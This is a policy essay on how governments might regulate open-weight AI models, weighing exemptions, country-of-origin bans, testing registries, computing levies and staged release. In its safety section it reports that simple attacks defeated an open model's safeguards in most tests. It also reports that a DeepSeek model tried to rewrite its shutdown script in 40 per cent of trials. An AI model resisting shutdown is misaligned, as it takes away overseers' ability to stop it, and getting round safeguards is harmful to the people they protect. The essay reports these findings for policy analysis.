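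Closed developers found other ways to protect themselves. Zhou reports that Anthropic limited what users could do with conversation histories, improved its detection of copying and began charging for some malicious requests that returned nothing useful. Anthropic said others could now extract 90 to 99 per cent less of Claude's reasoning. David Sacks suggested that such defences reduced the need for the government to act against open models. These defences cost Anthropic some revenue and inconvenience some honest customers, but they don't restrict people who use open models.

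### When only closed models have to wait

An exemption for open models can put closed developers at a disadvantage. Suppose a closed model and an equally capable open model are both ready on 1 September. The closed developer gives the government 30 days to test its model, while the open developer publishes immediately. Businesses can spend September building products on the open model, and some will not switch to the closed one in October. The review is voluntary, but industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem.

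Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said that a framework limited to closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, according to TechCentral.ie. Open and closed developers do not undergo the same examination, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought exempting open models could give Chinese open-source companies a boost that officials probably did not intend.

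The exemption could also persuade some developers to publish weights that they would otherwise have kept private. By the earlier rule, a profit-seeking company publishes if the gain from publishing, minus the profit lost to hosts, exceeds the extra cost (B − L > K). If only closed models face a review, and avoiding it is worth R, the company will publish if:

B − L + R > K

Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring a company $8 million but cost it $10 million in lost sales. The company would normally keep the weights private. But if a closed release would require a review and delay costing $5 million, and publishing would add no compliance costs, the company would be $3 million better off publishing.

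A company like Anthropic would not publish its best model to escape the August framework. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost $167 million for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, but publishing its best model could cost it billions. The incentive to publish is stronger for companies that earn little from selling access to their models, such as a chipmaker or a start-up that wants attention. I know of no developer that has published a model for this reason, so this effect remains a prediction.

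Users can move more easily than developers. A company that cannot get a closed model because it is under review can download an open one, and so can a criminal rejected by Anthropic's verification programme. If the open model has the same dangerous capability, delaying the closed one achieves little.

The exemption is more reasonable if open models stay several months behind the best closed ones. Officials could then test the closed models to learn what open models will soon be able to do, and defenders would have time to prepare. An American review that covered open models would also slow down Nvidia and Reflection, while Moonshot would ignore it. The government can still test an exempt open model after its release. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, judged Zhipu's September model the most capable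 open-weight model at hacking so far.

### How lending moved outside the banks

Finance offers good evidence that when rules cover only some of the firms in a market, business moves to the others. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) examines American mortgage lenders that take no deposits and therefore escape most bank regulation. These lenders' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Banks retreated most where new rules burdened them most, and the other lenders partly filled the gap. In the researchers' model, regulation accounted for about 60 per cent of these lenders' growth and technology for about 30 per cent.

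Official advice can have the same effect as a binding rule. In 2013, US regulators issued guidance meant to restrain banks' lending to heavily indebted companies. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk*, found that large, closely supervised banks cut this lending after supervisors clarified what they wanted, and that some of it moved to firms outside banking. Those firms then borrowed more from banks to fund the new loans, so part of the risk returned to the banks. The researchers did not find that the new lenders had looser standards, so we should not assume that a less regulated firm must be more reckless.

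The August framework is also voluntary and also applies to a few large companies that have reason to keep officials happy. But a borrower gets much the same money from a bank or a nonbank lender, whereas open models are often weaker than the best closed ones. A mortgage company also earns interest on the business it takes from a bank, while a developer that publishes its weights gives up some of its income. That loss should limit how many closed developers do the same.

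More importantly, the comparison with bank lending understates the risk of exempting open models, because the exemption is harder to reverse. When a loan moves from a bank to another lender, there is still only one loan, and regulators can supervise the new lender later. A published model doesn't replace the closed ones, and anyone can make more copies of it. If regulators decide a year later that the exemption was a mistake, they can apply new rules to future releases, but not to the copies people already have.

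### Bars on Chinese models

Proposals to bar models by national origin differ from testing rules because a Chinese developer such as Moonshot could do nothing to qualify. They therefore raise a separate question from the cost of compliance, although the two overlap in practice because most of the best open models are Chinese.

In 2025 the administration discussed an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach, according to Axios. Few hosts would sign such a guarantee, so the order might have worked much like a ban. Officials also considered using the Entity List, a trade blacklist that mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company. Zhipu is already on that list, but anyone can still download its models.

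Treasury secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July 2026, saying officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered that American companies should be free to use Chinese models and called claims of hidden back doors a misconception.

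Congress has concentrated on the government's own purchases.

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | DeepSeek technology in federal civilian agencies' systems | Issued by 19 October 2026 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal purchase and use of AI from companies linked to foreign adversaries | Introduced in June 2025 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal purchase and use of such models and of software that relies on them | Introduced on 1 October 2026 |
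| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Defence Department use of models from ten named companies, and of models derived from them | Still a proposal in mid-October 2026 |

Members of both parties introduced the two Acts. MeriTalk reports that the No Adversarial AI Act would allow exceptions if Congress and the White House budget office approved them. Section 1651 names Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, among others. Its definition of a derivative includes models that are fine-tuned, distilled, merged with others or compressed to run on cheaper machines.

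### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes an inquiry, begun in April, into where the models come from, how companies obtain them and whether American developers offer a good enough alternative. The inquiry used three companies as its main examples.

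Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

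Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese AI models but had not paid any Chinese developer, so downloads would be a better measure of this use than sales. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the leading public repository over the previous year, and that the best American open model ranked tenth in an independent comparison, behind six Chinese models.

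The chairmen compare this trend with the spread of cheap telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee considers AI models harder to trace than radios on towers, because people can download, adapt and rename them.

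The report's own evidence weakens the comparison. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. Changing a model also doesn't require physical work on towers. The committees accept that running Qwen on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Their concern about hidden origins is stronger, since Cursor's users could not have weighed a risk they did not know about.

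Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that the report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models and a standard for recording where a model came from. Companies would also produce an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The chairmen would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but they do not propose banning all commercial use. Democrats take control of the House in January, so the chairmen will need their support to turn any of this into law.

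### What a bar would do to American companies

None of these measures would stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer guests. They would affect Anysphere more. If Moonshot counted as a restricted company, the FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on Composer 2, even though Anysphere, an American company, finished the model and sells it under its own name.

A software company's response would depend on how much it earns from government business. Suppose a company earns $40 million a year, including $2 million from federal agencies, and replacing its Chinese model with an American one would cost an extra $3 million a year. It would lose less by giving up the federal customers. If agencies and their contractors brought in $10 million, it would switch models, probably for every customer, because maintaining two versions is expensive. Zhou expects this kind of caution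 among companies that serve the government or regulated industries. A narrow purchasing rule could therefore remove Chinese models from many private products too.

A full commercial ban would cost more, though nobody can say exactly how much. Tunguz and Demirer and colleagues found savings of 15 to 90 per cent from using open models, so a company spending $1 million a month on them might pay between about $1.2 million and $10 million a month for closed ones. Switching to an American open model would be cheaper but could mean worse results. In July, Nvidia's largest open model scored 47.7 on a general index, compared with 53.9 for Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6, according to Tom's Hardware. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models put useful pressure on prices and that a ban would set "an awful precedent".

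Barring models by country of origin would differ from imposing a heavy testing duty on all open models, because American developers of open models would gain some of the customers that Chinese developers lost. Nvidia has already invested about $800 million in one such American developer, Reflection. But a broad definition of derivatives could harm American developers too. A start-up that trained its model partly on DeepSeek's answers might lose defence customers if officials judged the model "substantially" derived from DeepSeek. Without complete records of its training data, the start-up could not easily prove otherwise. A large contractor can pay people to keep such records, but a small team that publishes adapted models for free may decide that selling to the government is not worth the trouble.

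## Can open frontier models be held to safety standards without being driven out?

Most open-weight models could meet a standard that tested their abilities before release, especially if someone other than the developer paid for the tests and the companies hosting the models took over the monitoring. A model that could help kill thousands of people would fail, and its developer would have to keep the weights private. The hardest cases are models that help both attackers and defenders, such as those skilled at hacking. Developers already release open-weight models of this kind within months of the first closed ones.

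### The case for stricter treatment

A mistaken release does more harm when nobody can reverse it. Suppose a new model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case it would cause $100 million of harm each month that criminals can use it. If the developer can withdraw it after a month, the expected harm is $5 million. If criminals keep using copies for two years, the expected harm is $120 million.

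The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Safeguards inside open models have also been weak in practice. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) studied the Zhipu model that US officials had judged the most capable open model at hacking. Simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but never worked against Claude's. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but AISI, which has no commercial stake, also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open models.

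Safety also depends on filters outside the model. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a test by the safety organization Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent with them. People who download the weights do not get those guardrails.

A standard that applies equally to open and closed models could still produce different results, because examiners would test a closed model with its filters and an open one without them.

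### The case for openness

Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to defend itself against July's attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls that overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

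Much of this dispute depends on timing. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in hospital software within a day. The software company needs 20 days to write a fix, and the hospital takes another 40 to install it. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers have about two months to exploit the flaw. If the software company gets it 90 days before everyone else, the hospital can install the fix about a month before attackers have the model. Open models are therefore most useful for defence when defenders get access first.

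Openness has other benefits that do not depend on timing. AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research. AI Frontiers points out that a buyer can inspect an open model for hidden faults and adapt it without showing private data to the developer. By August 2025, people had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The developer of an open model also cannot change or discontinue a copy that a business relies on.

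Open models are cheap to run, which helps attackers as well as defenders. AISI spent about $85 on a simulated attack on a company network with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same attack would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. At that price, a school could afford to test its own network, but a criminal could also afford to attack a thousand schools.

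AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that governments should restrict open models only on strong evidence of harm, because even the best models gave criminals a negligible advantage. The principle is still reasonable, but the claim about criminals is no longer true of hacking. It may still be true of many other abilities, so a model's skill at hacking does not justify treating every open model as dangerous.

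### The danger that a release adds

Marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available, can be written as a simple formula:

Added harm = h × T

h is the monthly harm that the model makes possible beyond existing tools. T is the number of months until something equally useful to criminals would have become available anyway. If h is $20 million and a rival will publish a similar model in three months, the release adds $60 million of harm. If nobody else would publish one for two years, it adds $480 million. The benefits of publishing early shrink in the same way, so a short T alone does not justify a release.

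DeepSeek adopted a version of this test on 3 December 2026. Its policy requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. Before publishing weights, the company will compare the model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. DeepSeek still makes the decision itself, but the policy shows that a large open-weight developer can accept a stricter standard for publication than for hosting.

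A closed model may be capable of helping a criminal, but it adds little to the existing danger if its safeguards stop it from doing so. Regulators should therefore compare the help an open model could give a criminal with the help a criminal can actually get elsewhere.

Judging models by marginal risk can also let the total danger rise gradually. Suppose each developer may publish a model that scores up to five points above the best open model on a test of dangerous skills. If the best open model now scores 50, six releases could raise the top score to 80 without anyone breaking the rule. A regulator could prevent this by setting a fixed ceiling that applies regardless of how many similar models are already available.

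### How far open models trail closed ones

The estimates differ because researchers measure different skills and use different dates.

| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |
| Epoch AI, 16 October 2026 | Hacking skill of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
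| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skill of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identified the first public closed model to match each open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. This lag grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

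AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and on long attacks against several simulated networks. On the short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In the United States, CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking skill comparable to that of Opus 4.6, but its general ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2.

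Barry's later study, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, compared the newer GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill. The 6–7 month lag it found overlaps with AISI's range, so the two studies do not show whether the gap is growing. AISI had warned that its result could not predict how soon open models would match the large jump in hacking skill that closed models made in April 2026.

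Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared open and closed models using METR's data on the length of tasks each model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The task length that closed models could manage doubled every 5.5 months. Open models lagged by 4.4 months, so at that rate closed models could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. The task length for open models doubled every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though such trends rarely stay that steady.

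The choice of test can greatly change the measured lag. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 on another index from Artificial Analysis. All these studies leave out models that companies use only internally, so open models are further behind the best existing models than the figures suggest.

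### What a short lag does to a rule for closed models

A rule that covers only closed models, as the current American framework does, stops protecting the public once someone releases an equally capable open model. By the estimates above, that may take two to seven months.

Defenders can do a lot in that time. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before similarly capable models spread. But each flaw then has to be fixed, and the fix protects only people who install it. According to Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. So a government that relies on a head start also has to help organizations install updates faster.

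A short lag also means the rule puts closed developers at a greater disadvantage. If an open competitor is 64 days behind and a review delays only the closed model by 30 days, the closed developer's lead falls to 34 days. The closed developer loses less of its lead if the open developer learns from the closed model's answers, because the open model's release would then be later too.

Extending the review to open models would remove this disadvantage but would also require rules that open developers could meet.

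### Testing at public expense

Governments already test some open models at public expense. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the model's weights.

Free tests would help most when a small cost would otherwise stop a company from publishing its weights. The developer in the earlier example kept its weights private because of a $5 million review, and would publish them if the public paid for the review. Even AI Frontiers, which opposes most restrictions, would accept mandatory outside evaluations before release if governments found them necessary. Developers would share the findings with officials and record why they decided to publish.

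But a free test is useful only if its result can change the decision to release the model. Neither government could have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, whatever the tests had found. Testers also need to receive the model before its weights are public, and they need enough staff to avoid causing long delays. Taxpayers may reasonably object to paying for Nvidia's tests, so a law could limit free tests to nonprofits and companies below a revenue threshold.

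### A registry of cleared models

Under Thomas's proposal, the supervising agency would keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed its tests, and companies could deploy only registered models in the United States. Each company would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model in a way that weakened its safeguards or increased its dangerous abilities. Thomas designed the registry mainly for foreign models, whose developers may ignore American rules.

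Suppose a start-up in Singapore publishes the weights of a model called Wren on 1 March. An American host submits it to the registry, and the agency tests it at public expense. The tests take 22 days, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 did. Wren passes the biology test but exceeds the limit for hacking. The host proposes to filter Wren's answers and check the identity of customers who do security work. It pays for a second test, which Wren passes. Wren joins the registry on 13 April, on condition that hosts use those safeguards. Other hosts that adopt them can offer Wren without testing it again.

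A medical software company then retrains Wren to summarize patients' records. It must sign the attestation before selling the modified copy, but retraining can weaken safeguards by accident, so the company cannot be sure the attestation is true. The agency could give the company a standard test of 200 dangerous requests and a limit on how many the model may answer. Official testing of every modified model would be impractical, because even at $1,000 each, testing 160,000 variants of Qwen would cost $160 million.

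A cybersecurity company, by contrast, wants to retrain Wren to find security flaws better, so it cannot honestly attest that it has not increased the model's dangerous abilities. Unless the agency can approve such retrained copies for verified customers, the registry would block some of the defensive work that supporters of open models value most.

A hobbyist who downloaded Wren on 1 March can keep running it at home, with or without its safeguards. If the agency finds a serious new flaw in June, it can make hosts stop offering the model, but it has no control over the hobbyist's copy.

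| Copy of Wren | Before 13 April | After 13 April | If the agency removes Wren in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an American host | Illegal to offer | Legal with the required safeguards | The host must switch it off |
| Modified and sold by an American company | Illegal to offer | Legal with an attestation | The company must switch it off |
| On a hobbyist's computer | Works | Works | Still works |

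Thomas accepts this weakness and argues that businesses account for most use of AI and much of the risk. That supports regulating hosts, which are among the few points where a government can still act after a model is published. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. But the registry, like other rules for hosts, would be least effective against criminals.

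Legislators would also have to decide whether a website that offers weights for download is "deploying" them. If it isn't, anyone could download Wren before it has been tested. Counting downloads as deployment would mean developers need permission to publish weights in the United States, which would make the registry a licensing system for open models. Developers could still publish abroad, so the licence would inconvenience law-abiding Americans more than anyone else.

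The registry could drive out harmless models if every model had to wait in the same queue. A threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt most open models, including some that are good at hacking, but without a threshold, the registry would have to cover thousands of small ones. With a short automatic test, models with low scores could join the registry the same day, and the agency's experts would examine the rest.

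### A levy on computing

Thomas wants the law to set a minimum and maximum for the levy on computing suppliers. If suppliers passed on a levy of 0.1 per cent, a company that rents $1 billion of computing to train a model would pay $1 million, and a university that rents $100,000 would pay $100. A compliance programme that cost every developer $20 million would be far harder on small ones.

The levy also suits open models because it doesn't depend on the developer making any sales. Someone who ran Kimi K3 on the $1,150-a-day machines in the earlier example would pay $1.15 a day to fund supervision. Moonshot would pay nothing for training in China, but American hosts would pay when they ran its models.

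The law would have to cover companies that use their own machines as well as those that rent computing. Otherwise, Google could train on its own chips without paying, while a start-up paid the levy on every hour it rented. The law would also need to separate AI from other computing, or film studios and weather forecasters would help pay for AI supervision. The levy would share out the cost of tests and examiners, but it would not address delays, lawsuits or copies of models on private machines.

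### Lighter rules for small developers

US banking rules become stricter as banks grow, but a bank's size can be a poor measure of the danger it poses. Silicon Valley Bank had about $200 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, too little to fall under the Federal Reserve's strictest rules. The government then protected all of the bank's depositors because it judged that the failure seriously endangered other banks.

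The mismatch is worse in AI, because a developer with little revenue can publish a very dangerous model. Legislators could therefore base paperwork requirements on the company's size and safety tests on the model's abilities. A company with $50 million in revenue might have to file only a short report and run an inexpensive screening test. If the model scored above a set level, officials would test it fully at public expense and hold it to the same safety limit as a model from OpenAI.

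Such tiers would also reduce what AI Frontiers calls a "regulatory cliff". Exemptions cover models well behind the frontier, but a developer that improves its open model can suddenly face uncertain liability with no clear way to comply. Developers would need to know before training where limits on publication begin, since they cannot recover the cost of a model they are not allowed to publish.

### Publishing in stages

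A developer can sell access to a model before publishing its weights. Until then, it can still watch for misuse, improve the safeguards or decide not to publish them. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, it first gave the model to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

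In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines, which publishes its own open models, considers both whether a model is safe and whether the people who would have to cope with it are ready. The company wants developers to choose the most open option that the evidence supports and to help defenders prepare before opening a model further. An unchanged model could therefore become safe enough to publish once software companies had fixed the flaws it could exploit.

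Staged release can even earn a developer money, because no other host can sell the model until the weights are out. But the developer can serve only as many customers as its computers can handle. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it did not have enough computers. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not.

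A waiting period protects people only if the developer is willing to extend it. Moonshot announced release dates for both Kimi models before outsiders had time to test them thoroughly. A law could instead require 30 days of hosted use and outside testing, after which the developer could publish the weights unless officials had identified and explained a specific danger. Without a deadline for officials, the waiting period could become permanent. Partners could also leak the weights early, so the weights should stay on the developer's own machines during this period where possible.

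### Protection from lawsuits

A developer that passes every test may still fear a lawsuit over something a stranger does with its model. A legal safe harbour protects people from some claims if they meet stated conditions. For example, one in American copyright law generally protects websites from claims over users' uploads if they remove infringing material when the owner complains. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour for open weights.

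An AI version could protect developers that had an independent body test the weights with safeguards removed, stayed below a published danger limit, reported the results honestly and warned hosts about flaws found later. An open-weight developer can do all of this. In the earlier example, a developer hoped to gain $3 million from publishing but faced a 1 per cent chance of a $500 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $5 million. If legal protection cut that chance to 0.1 per cent, the expected cost would fall to $500,000, and the developer would publish.

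Victims would bear some of the cost. If the tests missed a danger, people harmed by the model might be unable to recover anything from its developer, and the criminal who used it would probably have little money. Developers would also have less reason to exceed the standard. Congress could use part of the computing levy to compensate victims, withdraw protection from developers that hid bad results, and update the standard often enough that developers could not protect themselves by passing outdated tests.

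### Sharing the cost of an open model

Safety rules that open models can meet will not help much if nobody can afford to train the models. Interconnects considers Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax financially precarious, which strengthens the case for its proposed consortium to fund open models. If a model cost $2 billion and 50 companies split the cost equally, each would pay $40 million. Members could influence the model's size and get early access so they can build tools for it.

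A consortium could also make supervision easier. Regulators would deal with one organization that had a budget for tests and security, and its members could try out the model privately before it was released. According to Mozilla, a Swiss consortium has already trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, because most capable open models now come from China.

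A company can refuse to pay and still download the finished model, so it will join only if early access and a say in the design are worth $40 million to it. Interconnects also raises doubts about consortia, because training a good model takes focus and 50 members will want different things. Public money would reduce the free-rider problem but might add a government's demands to the members'.

### Small models from closed developers

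Closed developers can keep their best models private and release smaller ones openly. OpenAI released its open model GPT-OSS two days before GPT-5 in August 2025. According to AI Frontiers, the company approved the release partly because the model was less capable than the best closed models. Interconnects expects many more such models, built for particular tasks and easy for users to adapt.

Small open models preserve many of the benefits of openness. Hospitals can run them without sending records elsewhere, researchers can study them, and start-ups can adapt them cheaply. But small models put less pressure on the prices of the best closed models. Closed developers would also decide how good the open models could be, and a company is unlikely to publish a small model that takes many customers from its large one.

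Small models will not always be harmless either. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that can run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year or less. A small model published in late 2027 might therefore be as good at hacking as the closed models that worried officials in 2026, and it would need the same tests before release.

Thinking Machines is studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. Separation looks more promising in biology than in hacking. A developer could leave specialist material about dangerous viruses out of the training data, and most users would never notice. But programmers need a model that can find security flaws in order to fix them, and attackers can use the same skill to exploit those flaws.
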